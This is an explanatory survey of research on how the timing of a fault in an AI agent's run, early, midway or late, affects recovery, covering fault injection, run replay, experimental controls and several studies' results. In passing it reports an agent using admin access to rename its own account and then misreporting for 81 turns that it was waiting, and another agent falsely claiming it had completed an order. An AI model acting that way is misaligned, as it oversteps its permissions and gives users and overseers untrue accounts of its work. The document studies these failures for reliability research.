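# How the timing of a fault in an AI agent's run affects recovery

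## What is meant by a fault, its timing and recovery

An AI agent is a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply, connected to tools that let it run commands, read files, fill in forms and send messages. The agent works through a task in many steps, and something can go wrong at any of them. For example, a tool may return a wrong number, or the model may misread a correct one. Sometimes the agent corrects the mistake and finishes the task, but the mistake can also remain in the work to the end. Researchers who study the timing of faults want to know whether it matters when in a run the mistake occurs, and if so, why.

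### How an agent run works

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the actions it requests. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with either a request to use a tool or a final answer. If the reply is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex repeats this cycle until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool. A step is one action and the observation that comes back. A trajectory is the full record of the steps in a run.

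Anthropic gives a short example run in the documentation for its agent software. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the file and the tests, edits the file, runs the tests again and tells the user that they pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Comparing run lengths from different authors therefore requires knowing what each means by a turn.

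A harness can also cut a run short. With a cap of two turns, the run in Anthropic's example would have stopped before the edit. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, covers caps on turns, messages, time, cost and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When a run reaches a cap, the agent has to stop, and the software scores whatever exists at that point, nearly always as incorrect. The agent's remaining budget is the number of steps it can still take before reaching the cap.

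At each step the model works only from what the harness sends it. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt within a turn contains the whole previous prompt, with the latest results added at the end. A wrong number from the tenth step is therefore still there, unchanged, at the fortieth. The prompt can grow only until it approaches the limit of the context window, which is the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call, including its own reply. When a long run nears that limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost. Screenshots can be dropped sooner. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop programs, keeps only the 20 most recent screenshots in the model's view.

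Files, databases and mailboxes make up the environment in which the agent acts, and their contents don't disappear with age. A wrong number in a spreadsheet stays there even if its source is no longer in the model's context.

### Faults, correction and recovery

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents the distinction that engineers of dependable computer systems draw between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a possible cause of trouble, an error is a departure from the correct state, and a failure is a breach of what the task required. A wrong number that sits in a workbook for forty steps is an error the whole time, but it causes no failure if the agent fixes it before the report goes out. Writers on agents don't use these words very strictly, and they often use "fault" for the mistake as well as its cause. Knowing who made the mistake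 matters more than these differences in wording.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes fault injection as deliberately introducing faults at selected interfaces to observe what follows. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) places a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Once per run, this layer can make a tool time out, remove a tool, reject a call as though a parameter had been renamed, or return a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent.

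A natural error is one the agent makes itself. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to message a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat to ask where to find a code repository. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. An experimenter would be unlikely to think of this error. Experimenters can replay such an error later, for the same agent or a different one, and it still counts as natural.

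Some faults, such as timeouts, produce an error message. A silent fault produces none, so the agent has to infer it from other evidence, such as a total that doesn't add up. Kraishan's wrong value is a silent fault (Kraishan calls it "quiet") because the call succeeds, the answer has the right form, and only the content is false. Natural errors can be just as silent. In a run that Hu and colleagues reproduce, the model Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual order with the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and continued anyway. The mistake became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

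Correction means undoing the effect of the fault, whether or not the agent then completes the task. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that makes a malformed tool call, sees that the intended change has not happened, and issues a proper call. How much the agent has to undo depends on what the fault has affected. Kraishan's false values change only what the agent reads, not the underlying data, so an agent that requests the value again before acting on it has nothing else to repair. The chat account is harder to correct because, as Wang and colleagues point out, its name is stored in a shared system outside the agent, so returning the agent to its state before the mistake would leave the account renamed.

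Recovery means finishing the task correctly despite the fault, and the agent's claim that it has done so is not evidence of recovery. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Correcting the fault is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. An agent may use its last step to correct a wrong figure and have no steps left to send the report. It may also leave a wrong figure in a draft that no final document uses and still deliver a correct report.

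Not all researchers score recovery this way. Hu and colleagues require the finished work to meet every item on the task's checklist. Kraishan compares the final state with the state the same model reached on the same task without a fault, so a model that gets the task wrong in the same way in both runs counts as having recovered. This keeps a model's general weakness out of the score but makes "recovery" a looser term. Kraishan also records separately whether the agent changed course and whether it noticed the problem, judged by whether its next words treat the tool's result as a problem. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, asks that any claim of recovery name the fault, the state or effect that should stay intact, the expected continuation and the measurements that will be used to judge the claim. Jarmak also asks for a fault-free run of the same work for comparison.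 Agents fail often enough without a fault that a failed run alone is weak evidence of the fault's effect.

### Onset and fault age

The timing of a fault can mean its onset or its age. Onset is the step at which the fault enters, counted from the start or expressed as a share of the run. Fault age is the number of steps the agent has taken since then, so it increases with every step.

Researchers use both onset and fault age to measure timing. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, defines failure timing as the number of steps before the first wrong one, which is onset. Hu and colleagues use "takeover depth", the number of steps since the mistake that caused the failure, which is fault age. They have an agent take over a run that has already gone wrong, between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. The agent gets no warning in either test that something is wrong. A depth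 curve plots recovery against timing and can have either quantity on its horizontal axis. The two resulting curves show different relationships, even when both slope downwards.

Expressing onset as a share of the run is also complicated because a fault can lengthen the run. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A fault at operation 10 is then halfway through the planned task but an eighth of the way through the actual run.

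Fault age can also be used to date what happens after the mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mark three points in a failed run: the decisive error, the step after which they see no successful repair, and the first visible sign of trouble. In their illustration, these fall at steps 4, 7 and 14, or fault ages 0, 3 and 10. The agent had three steps to save the run, and the first visible sign came seven steps after that. Zhao and colleagues add that "unrecoverable" describes what they observed in the record, and that a repair may still have been possible.

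Simple arithmetic connects the two quantities. Hu and colleagues write the step at which an agent takes over as

c = t_r + d,

where t_r is the onset and d the fault age. If the harness ends the run after L steps, the remaining budget at that point is L − c. It follows that nobody can move the onset and leave everything else where it was. If the fault age stays the same, a later onset means a longer history and, under the same limit, fewer steps left. If the takeover step stays the same, a later onset means a younger fault.

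### One wrong figure at three points in a 60-step task

Suppose an agent has to prepare a company's travel budget for next year. Without mistakes the job takes 60 steps, and the harness ends any run after step 70. In steps 1 to 10 the agent collects this year's spending from ten regional offices and enters it in a workbook. In steps 11 to 29 it calculates totals and compares them with last year's. At step 30 it copies the office figures into the summary table of the budget proposal. In steps 31 to 54 it works on forecasts, charts and text, except at step 45, when it mails a draft to the office managers. It writes the covering letter to the finance director at step 55, makes a last check at step 59 and sends everything off at step 60.

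The Leeds office spent £48,000. At one of three points the agent writes £84,000 instead, and no error message appears.

| | Fault at step 10 | Fault at step 30 | Fault at step 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wrong figure goes | Workbook | Summary table of the proposal | Covering letter |
| Steps of history before the fault | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| Later planned steps that could depend on it | up to 50 | up to 30 | up to 5 |
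| Steps left before the harness ends the run | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Share of the plan carried out, including this step | 17% | 50% | 92% |

The numbers of dependent steps are upper limits, since a step that only formats the chart for another office does not use the Leeds figure. They also count steps that may come to depend on the wrong figure later, because in all three cases no step depends on it yet when it enters.

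If the agent rereads its entry at the next step and notices the mistake, it only has to correct one number in one place, whether that step is 11, 31 or 56. The amount of spoiled work is the same in each case, though the cases still differ in how much history the model has to read, how many steps remain and how much of the plan is complete.

If the agent notices the slip only in the last check, at step 59, the history is equally long in all three cases and 11 steps remain in each, but the fault ages are 49, 29 and 4. The wrong figure from step 10 has gone into the totals, the comparisons, the summary table, the forecasts, the charts and the letter, as well as the mail that the office managers received at step 45. The wrong figure from step 30 has affected the proposal and the same mail, but the workbook is still right. The wrong figure from step 55 is in one sentence of a letter that has not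 been sent, and it differs from the figure in both the workbook and the proposal.

A late fault has a long history before it and little work that depends on it, while an early fault has a short history before it and, unless the agent catches it soon, a lot of work that depends on it. Moving a fault from early to late therefore changes several possible causes of failure at once, not necessarily in the same direction. A long history may make the evidence the agent needs harder to find, a small remaining budget leaves less room for repair, and an agent near the end of its plan may be less likely to reconsider it. These would all make recovery from a late fault harder, but having little dependent work to redo would make it easier. An immediate error message also matters, because little work comes to depend on the fault if the agent acts on the message.

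Equal recovery from faults at steps 10 and 55 could mean that timing has no effect, or that two large effects have cancelled out. Lower recovery at step 55 is also ambiguous, and the remedy depends on the cause. Raising the limit from 70 to 100 steps would help if the agent ran out of steps, but if the long history caused the drop, the extra steps would mostly make the history longer.

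## How experiments place a fault at a chosen step

To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to put a fault at a chosen step and keep as much else as possible the same. The two main ways to do this are to tamper with a tool call or its result while the agent is running, or to restore the files and messages from one step of a recorded run and let an agent continue from there. Tampering produces injected faults, while a restored run can also contain a natural error.

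### Tampering with a live run

Software placed between the agent and its tools, like Kraishan's, can change a call or its result. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes such an injector for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For each call, the injector reads the tool's name and arguments and uses a seeded random number generator to select a fault or none. It then forwards the call to the real tool, alters the reply if the fault requires, and writes a log entry. Some faults act earlier, for instance by delaying the reply or never sending one. Reusing the seed reproduces the same schedule of faults. One setting lets every call through unchanged, so experimenters can check that the injector itself doesn't disturb the agent.

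In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tampered with the call instead of the reply. The agents worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, but before the tool ran, the software replaced one argument with a wrong value of a valid kind, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. The tool then worked normally and returned, for example, the weather in Manchester. The agent could recover only by noticing that the result was for the wrong city and asking again.

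Gurram compared runs of the same task by the same model with and without the swap, using 1,085 pairs from seven models. The outcome was wrong in 52.4% of the clean runs and 74.5% of the runs with one bad argument, so the swap raised the share by 22 points. Without the clean runs, failures that would have happened anyway would be counted as effects of the swap. In 286 pairs only the run with the swap went wrong, but in 47 only the clean run did.

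The clean runs also helped show that Gemini-2.0-Flash only appeared robust to the swap. The model ran no tool in 165 of its 175 injected runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt, and its error rate was 94.9% without the swap and 95.4% with it. It usually wrote the call and the final answer together, and the harness took the answer and ended the run. An earlier version of Gurram's analysis made the model appear to reject 95% of the injections, but Gurram has since withdrawn that scoring method. In the 376 pairs where the injected run made at least one call and no call failed the tools' checks, the swap raised the error rate by 44.7 percentage points. That figure is closer to the fault's effect once it enters a run, but it covers only pairs selected by what the agent did after the injection.

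The swap always happens at the first call, so the study measures its effect at only one point in the run. The same swap at the tenth call might do more or less harm.

### Restoring a run and continuing from it

A checkpoint is a saved environment state and history from which a run can resume. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) built checkpoints from failed runs of programming agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The faults were errors the agents made on their own.

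For each failed run, they start a fresh copy of the task's software environment and execute the recorded commands again in order. After every command they compare the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. If anything else differs, they discard the run. At intervals of five or ten steps they save the whole environment. They then give the agent the recorded messages up to a saved step, add nothing, and let it continue with what is left of its 100 steps. Repeating this with new random seeds gives an estimate of

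V(h_t) = the probability of success from the history h_t, with 100 − t steps left.

If V falls sharply between two neighbouring steps, the run was damaged there. The method needs many continuations, an average of 331 for each failed run of the main agent. It also works only where commands give the same output every time they are run. Of the 94 runs that Shen and colleagues tried to rebuild, 70 passed the checks, and the others printed values that change from one execution to the next.

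Other experiments restore runs differently. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) feeds the recorded results back to the agents up to the chosen point, then lets them act live. *AndroidFlux* replays a natural error in a live phone emulator and presents the earlier steps to the agent as its own, even if another model took them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), the paper on the CUA-Recovery benchmark, has agents take over their own failed runs.

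A restored state can appear identical to the original and still lead to a different run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states whose digital fingerprints matched the originals exactly. Some of the simulated tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which call would fail next. Saving that position as well removed every difference. A fixed script chose the actions in this test, and the final grade never changed, so it is unknown how much such differences affect a real agent. Restored copies need to be compared with the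 uninterrupted run, because comparing them only with one another would have missed the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also separate editing the history from editing the environment. In the travel-budget example, an experimenter might change the wrong Leeds figure in the agent's messages to £48,000 but leave £84,000 in the workbook. The agent would then see a record of itself typing a figure that the file contradicts, which no ordinary run would produce. This edit tests the effect of what the agent is shown while the error remains in the file. To measure the whole effect of the error, the experimenter has to go back to before it happened or change both the history and the file.

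Restored runs need a matched run too, because an agent that gets a second try may succeed by luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether one corrected action could rescue a failed run in a simulated back office. They restored the state just before the chosen step, then let the agent continue five times after the corrected action and five times after its original action. The score is the success rate with the corrected action minus the rate with the original. They dropped 40 of 143 candidate runs because their outcomes were not stable enough on restart. An experimenter who adds a fault at a checkpoint similarly needs to compare continuations with the fault to continuations from the same point without it.

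### Runs that were failing from the start

*Before the Fall*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses a method called Delta-Minimal Failing Prefixes to find out whether an agent was failing from the start or a later step caused the failure. A prefix is the part of a run from the beginning up to some step. The method replays the agent many times from the end of a prefix and from the beginning of the run, then compares how often it fails in each case.

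As an invented example, suppose an agent fails in 9 of 10 replays from the beginning and 9 of 10 from step 12. The task was too hard for the agent, and a fault at step 12 doesn't explain the failures. If it instead fails in 2 of 10 replays from the beginning and 9 of 10 from step 12, something in the first twelve steps made failure more likely. If the results vary too much between replays, the method classifies the run as unstable and doesn't identify a step.

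The experiment used older models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families on calendar, refund, file and inventory tasks. Of 25 natural failures, 13 went wrong at a later step, 5 were failing from the start, and 7 were unstable. Another 50 failures had mild injected faults, which altered evidence, memory or an argument without directly breaking the environment. Only 7 of these went wrong at a later step, while 20 were failing from the start and 23 were unstable, so counting all 50 as failures to recover from the injected fault would have been badly misleading.

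Shen and colleagues screened tasks in advance to exclude hopeless ones, because a mistake can't lower a chance of success that is already zero. They ran each of 150 tasks eight times and took failed runs only from tasks that the agent had solved two to six times. This left 21 tasks for their main agent, which had solved 77 of the others every time and 28 never.

### Faults that miss their intended step

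Kraishan set each fault to fire on the first suitable tool call at or after step T/2, rounded down, where T is the number of user turns in the task. But an agent may make several calls in one user turn. The median task had five turns, which puts the target at step 2, while the median reference solution took seven calls. The median fault fired at step 3, and 42.1% fired at step 1 or 2. Most of the faults therefore came early in the run rather than midway.

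The type of fault also affected its timing. A timeout or a false value can occur on almost any call, but a missing tool or a renamed parameter has no effect until the agent calls the affected tool, and sometimes the agent never did. Kraishan left out the runs in which no fault fired, so the results for missing tools and renamed parameters cover only runs in which the agent chose to call the affected tool.

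| | No fault | Timeout | False value | Missing tool | Renamed parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median step at which the fault fired | – | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of runs in which it fired | – | 99% | 97% | 71% | 74% |
| Same end state as a separate fault-free run | 63.3% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 39.9% | 59.2% |
| Extra steps | +0.01 | +0.53 | +0.56 | +1.47 | +1.85 |
| Runs stopped by the 15-call cap | 23.2% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 31.7% |

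With no fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a score near 60% after a timeout is within ordinary variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

The remaining differences are weak evidence of a timing effect. Runs with a fault at step 5 hit the cap more often, perhaps because fewer calls remained. But these faults also led to more extra steps, which could make a run hit the cap whenever the fault fired. Lateness alone can't explain the low score for missing tools, since renamed parameters fired just as late and scored about as well as timeouts. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and false values, which fired at the same median step. Because of the error message rather than timing, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.6% of runs after a timeout, compared with 58.8% after a false value.

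Other studies choose the step at random. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects a fault at each eligible tool step with a set probability, and notes that tasks with more steps are therefore more likely to have a fault. If the probability is 10% and the draws are independent, a task with 5 eligible steps has a 41% chance of at least one fault, and a task with 30 has a 96% chance. Lower success on longer tasks would then be partly due to the number of faults, regardless of when they occur.

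### Evidence that comes too late

Two agents given the same fault at the same step can face different tests, because each chooses what to look at next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore records whether the agent receives evidence against a fault before first using the affected fact. Evidence counts only if it appears in the text the model sees and, together with the rules the agent already has, contradicts the false statement.

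In simulated customer-service work for an airline and a shop, He and colleagues injected silent faults into the tools' responses. The tools gave a return date that was too early, the wrong kind of payment or the wrong option for an ordered item, or they reported a change to a reservation that was never made. The researchers used 30 cases of each kind, and included a case only after showing that ordinary tool calls could reveal the contradiction before the agent had to use the false information. They tested five agents, each only on tasks it had first solved without a fault, for a total of 1,191 faulted runs. The counts below come from the first run of each case.

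With the false dates and payment types, the evidence came in the same tool result as the fault, such as a return flight that was now earlier than the outbound one. Agents still relied on the false date in all 149 runs and on the false payment type in 89 of 150. With the wrong item options, agents relied on the false option in 15 of 25 runs where the evidence came before first use, and in 32 of 33 where it came afterwards. He and colleagues treat this difference as descriptive because the agents' own behaviour determined when the evidence arrived.

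Agents relied on the false report about the reservation in 101 of 141 runs. In 44 of those runs, they eventually saw that the reservation was unchanged, but they saw this before first use in only 17 and later in the other 27. The total of 44 therefore overstates how often agents relied on the report despite having seen the evidence. The agents also differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before first use in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in any of its 30.

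In a paired check with four of the agents, He and colleagues removed an interface cue to read the reservation again. Agents then reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and the evidence no longer came before first use in any of them. Reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115.

The agent still stood by the false report at the end of 14 of the 17 runs with early evidence, but it had dropped the claim by the end of 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence. Dropping a claim does not correct the mistake if the claim's effects remain, so He and colleagues distinguish preventing the first mistake, revising the belief and repairing the damage.

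Differences in when faults start make their effects harder to compare. An early fault leaves more steps in which evidence against the false fact can appear, but also more steps in which the agent can use that fact before the evidence appears.

### Splitting a timing effect into parts

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) is an unusually careful attempt, from robotics, to break a timing effect into its components. It tests robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, not language-model agents. The disturbances are changes to the robot's situation, such as a shifted camera or a moved block, rather than mistakes by the robot.

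The simulated robot carries out five instructions in a row, and the change affects one of them. Each case has three runs that share every action until that instruction begins. In the Base run nothing changes. In the Pre run the change is in place when the instruction begins, and in the Mid run the same change arrives while the arm is moving. The difference in success rates then splits exactly:

Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre).

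The first term on the right is the effect of working in a changed world, and the second is the effect of timing. Averaged over ten policies and the eight main changes, the figures in percentage points are −6.9 = −9.3 + 2.4. Comparing Mid with Base alone would have shown the 6.9-point loss, but not that the same change did more harm when present from the start.

The benefit of late arrival depends on the kind of change. Changes to what the robot sees, such as camera noise, caused a drop 5.4 points smaller when they arrived mid-motion. For physical changes, the timing effect was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9, so Pakdamansavoji found no effect in either direction.

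Further runs tested where the benefit came from. When the change arrives, the robot's arm is already partway to the goal, and the robot may have a queue of movements planned from the clean view. A flush run discards the queue. A rewind run discards it too, and puts the arm and the policy's memory back as they were when the instruction began, but leaves the world changed. Rewinding removed the benefit for all ten policies, with success 3.0 to 20.4 points below Mid. Flushing varied in effect across the six policies that have a queue. In X-VLA, most of the benefit came from the queue, while in three others it came mainly from the arm's position and the policy's memory.

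The rewound robot should have done as well as in the Pre run, but for several policies it did worse, largely because it had fewer steps left. A rewound run had only the steps remaining in Mid, typically 28 to 66 fewer than the 360 in Pre. When Pakdamansavoji limited Pre to the same number of steps, the largest gap shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3. This last check was exploratory, but it shows that a shortage of steps can easily look like an effect of timing.

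The sizes of these effects don't carry over to language-model agents, which have no arm in motion, but the experimental design could. An experimenter could let an agent continue after a late fault with its full history, then with the same files but a fresh history, and then with a different number of steps left.

### Controls for comparing early, middle and late faults

Suppose a researcher compares the effect of inserting the wrong Leeds figure at steps 10, 30 and 55. Only runs that reach step 55 can receive the fault there. Runs that fail at step 20 are therefore counted in the step 10 group but not in the step 55 group, which makes late faults look easier to recover from. Restoring the same fault-free runs to all three steps removes this bias, but the result then applies only to runs that would have reached step 55 without the fault.

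Each onset also needs its own fault-free continuations as a baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent restored at step 10 finishes correctly 70% of the time without the fault and 55% with it, while an agent restored at step 55 finishes correctly 95% of the time without the fault and 75% with it. Recovery is higher after the late fault, but the late fault lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 15 for the early one.

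A sound comparison needs several other controls:

- The false value should be the same at each onset, and equally silent. The experimenter should record when evidence against it appears and when the agent first uses it.
- The onset should be in agent steps, and the experimenter should fix it without looking at outcomes. Pakdamansavoji computes it from the Base run. The report should also give the steps at which the faults really entered.
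- Each run should receive one fault. Runs in which it never fires should stay in the main count. Pakdamansavoji gives such cases their Base outcome and reports some results separately for the cases in which the change did occur.
- A restored run with no fault added should behave like the original. In CALVIN-MAX, 283 of 293 such checks reproduced the Base run exactly. Shen and colleagues also restarted five tasks from step 0 and found success rates consistent with those of ordinary runs.
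- The experiment should include both a common cap on the whole run and an equal number of steps after each fault. Shen and colleagues repeated their measurements on ten runs with the full 100 steps available at every checkpoint. The point of greatest damage stayed within three steps of its earlier place in six of them, and where it moved further, it moved later.
- Each onset needs many continuations. When Shen and colleagues measured 30 checkpoints twice, with eight continuations each time, the typical difference was zero, but at one checkpoint the two estimates of the success rate were 38 points apart.

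These controls show the net effect of moving a fault. To separate its causes, the experimenter has to vary one while holding the others fixed, for example by shortening the history without changing the files.

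## Recovery from faults that start early, midway or late

Experiments differ on whether early or late faults do more harm. Early errors did more harm to agents that operate phones, while late errors did more harm to models working through a fixed series of science questions. Losing a message between two agents late in the run was the most harmful in some set-ups and the least harmful in others. Much of this variation, but not all, comes from differences in what the agents could still check or redo after the fault.

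### The cost of an error in phone tasks

In *AndroidFlux*, 18 agents took over recorded phone runs near the first mistake. The 312 mistakes arose naturally when 21 models attempted 104 tasks. Gemini Flash 3.0 located the first mistake in each run. On runs that people had also labelled, 90.8% of the steps it picked were right.

Each agent continued each run from two points. The first is just before the wrong action, so the agent chooses that step itself. At the second, the wrong action is already in the history and has taken effect on the phone. The earlier steps, the difficulty of the task and the awkwardness of continuing a run that another model may have begun are the same in both cases, so any difference in success shows how much the error hurt the agent's chances.

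GUI-Owl-7B, a model trained to operate screens, finished 40.4% of the tasks when starting from before the error and 27.2% when starting from after it, a drop of 13 percentage points. Gemini Flash 3.8 did slightly better from after the error (61.5%) than from before it (58.3%). The measure compares the wrong action with whatever the agent would have done at that step, which may be just as wrong, so the drop relative to a correct action is probably larger.

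The researchers also tested whether one good action after the error would help. For the 196 errors that had both successful and failed recovery attempts, they took the first action from one attempt of each kind. They carried out each action on the phone and let the agents continue. The gain is the difference in success between the two.

| Steps before the error | Errors | Gain from resuming before the error (points) | Gain from a good first action after it (points) |
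|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 | −1.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 | +7.55 |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 | +5.86 |

An early error did more than twice as much harm as a late one (8.76 points against 3.41). The good action had no benefit after an early error but a clear one after a midway or late error. Its gain minus the gain from resuming before the error rose by 12.22 points from the earliest group to the latest, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 20.8. That interval is for both changes combined, and the drop in harm makes up less than half of the total, so the evidence that late errors do less harm is weaker than the interval might suggest.

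*AndroidFlux* attributes the pattern to the length of the agent's history. After an early mistake, the agent has little to reread and can try again with little effort, while after a late one it mostly needs the single action that gets it back on course. That may be right, but the test did not vary the length of the history separately from the timing of the mistake. One good action could also help more late in a run because fewer good actions have to follow it.

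The combined change had the same sign for 17 of the 18 agents, but half of the errors came from runs of at most 10 steps. In runs of 17 steps or more, the change was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 18.0, so the pattern may not extend to long tasks.

The errors also arose on their own rather than at randomly assigned steps, so an error at step 2 may differ in kind from one at step 9. Recovery depends heavily on the kind of error. *AndroidFlux* distinguishes slips in carrying out a sound plan from wrong turns, where the action works but leads away from the goal. General-purpose models recovered from 61.0% of the errors by Gemini Flash 3.0, which had one of the largest shares of slips, but from only 10.0% of those by Qwen3-VL-2B, half of which were wrong turns. If wrong turns are more common near the start of a run, early errors will look harder to recover from even if timing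 itself has no effect.

The agents took over immediately after the error, at fault age 0, before any later work depended on it. This rules out one confounding factor, the damage that builds up when an error stays in a run. Early errors still did more harm than later ones.

### Late faults in a fixed series of questions

In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order with injected faults. They split 620 problems from biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into 3 to 13 questions each and asked eight models the questions one at a time. A turn is one question and the model's reply, including any tool calls. They injected a fault by changing the text of one question. Each model also worked through the unaltered series, and a run counted as a success only if both the final answer and the working were right.

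In one example, a model has to find the largest possible error in the volume of a cone. At the third turn, it correctly works out that the uncertainty in the height contributes 10π/3 cubic centimetres. The altered fourth question mentions a worksheet that lists this contribution as 20π/3 and asks the model to use that figure. The model does so, and its final answer is 73.3 cubic centimetres instead of 62.8.

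Seven of the 13 kinds of fault could start at different points in the series. The table shows the loss of accuracy averaged over the eight models.

| Fault | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific term replaced by another expression | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Units changed | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Symbols made ambiguous | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Necessary condition left out | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
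| Value that contradicts an earlier result | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Correlation presented as a cause | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Unsuitable method suggested | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Late faults did more harm than early ones in every row, though some of the gaps are small and two kinds of fault were worst midway. The kind of fault mattered far more than its position. A misleading causal claim at the start did about four times as much harm as a change of units near the end. One model can also account for much of an average. When the question suggested an unsuitable method, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 43.0 points if the fault came early and 75.2 if it came late, while the other seven models lost an average of 28.8 and 31.9.

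Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late fault leaves less opportunity to verify and correct. This is likely in their design because the series of questions is fixed. A model that has doubts at the last question can act on them only in its last reply, whereas an agent operating a phone can go back a screen or take extra steps to make a repair. Early and late questions also differ in what they require, so moving a fault changes its content and what depends on it as well as its timing.

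Having more questions left did not often help the models recover. Lyu and colleagues compared each altered run with its unaltered twin, turn by turn, and recorded when the fault first affected the model's information, progress or reasoning. Of the effects that lasted beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still there at the final turn and 17.1% had disappeared. In their study, "recovered" means that the effect disappeared, which is a weaker standard than finishing the task correctly. The 17.1% excludes effects confined to a single turn, so it understates how often the models recovered.

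Some faults took a while to show an effect. At least two turns passed between the fault and the failure in 74% of failures with false citations and 58% of those with altered data. In the meantime, the models carried on as normal. Faults in the evidence lowered task success by 21.7 points on average but reduced the share of turns that moved the task forward by only 1.2 points.

### Whether the lost information is still available

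*When Messages Go Wrong* shows that the harm from a late fault can depend almost entirely on how the agents are connected. The experiments used teams of agents that pass messages to each other, and the injected fault was a message that never arrived: the request that tells a worker agent what to do, the observation a tool returns, or the evidence the worker hands on when it finishes.

The researchers connected the agents in three ways. In the sequential team, a planner instructs the worker, and the worker's evidence goes through a verifier to the agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical team, one supervisor instructs the worker and receives the evidence. The flat team is like the sequential one, except that the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent. The researchers compared only runs that had succeeded without a fault and in which the fault could enter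 at all three stages. The table gives the success rates of DeepSeek V4 Flash on administrative web tasks.

| Team | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Losing the last message did the most harm in the sequential and hierarchical teams and the least in the flat team. Two Qwen models showed the same contrast. After evidence was lost, the sequential and hierarchical teams never succeeded, while the flat team succeeded at least 96.4% of the time.

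In these tasks the worker calls tools in a loop, so it may see the missing data again. In the sequential and hierarchical teams, DeepSeek had 110 runs with a lost observation. The worker later received another table of data in 82 of them, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs in which it received no further table failed. The loop has ended by the time the worker hands over its evidence, and none of the 110 matching runs with lost evidence contained another tool call. In the flat team, the evidence still arrived by the direct route.

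The order reversed on three other sets of tasks, which involved a discussion site, software bugs and office work. Every run there failed when a request or observation was lost before the worker had found anything, because no later step obtained the information again. The flat team often still succeeded when evidence was lost after the worker had found it, with success rates of 92.7% to 100% on the discussion site, depending on the model, and 42.9% to 100% on the office tasks.

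The 82 runs that received another table may have been easier to begin with, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that the second table is why they succeeded. A further test is more convincing because the researchers controlled access to the evidence. They corrupted the evidence and gave the team a way to check it and request a fresh copy. With this protection, the sequential team succeeded in all 18 runs, up from none. When the same fault also corrupted the fresh copies, the team failed every run again. The flat team succeeded in all 18 runs unless the fault also reached its direct route, in which case it failed every time.

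Across a wider mix of faults, switching to the flat team, which provided a second route, recovered between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a better model recovered between 0.2% and 4.5%.

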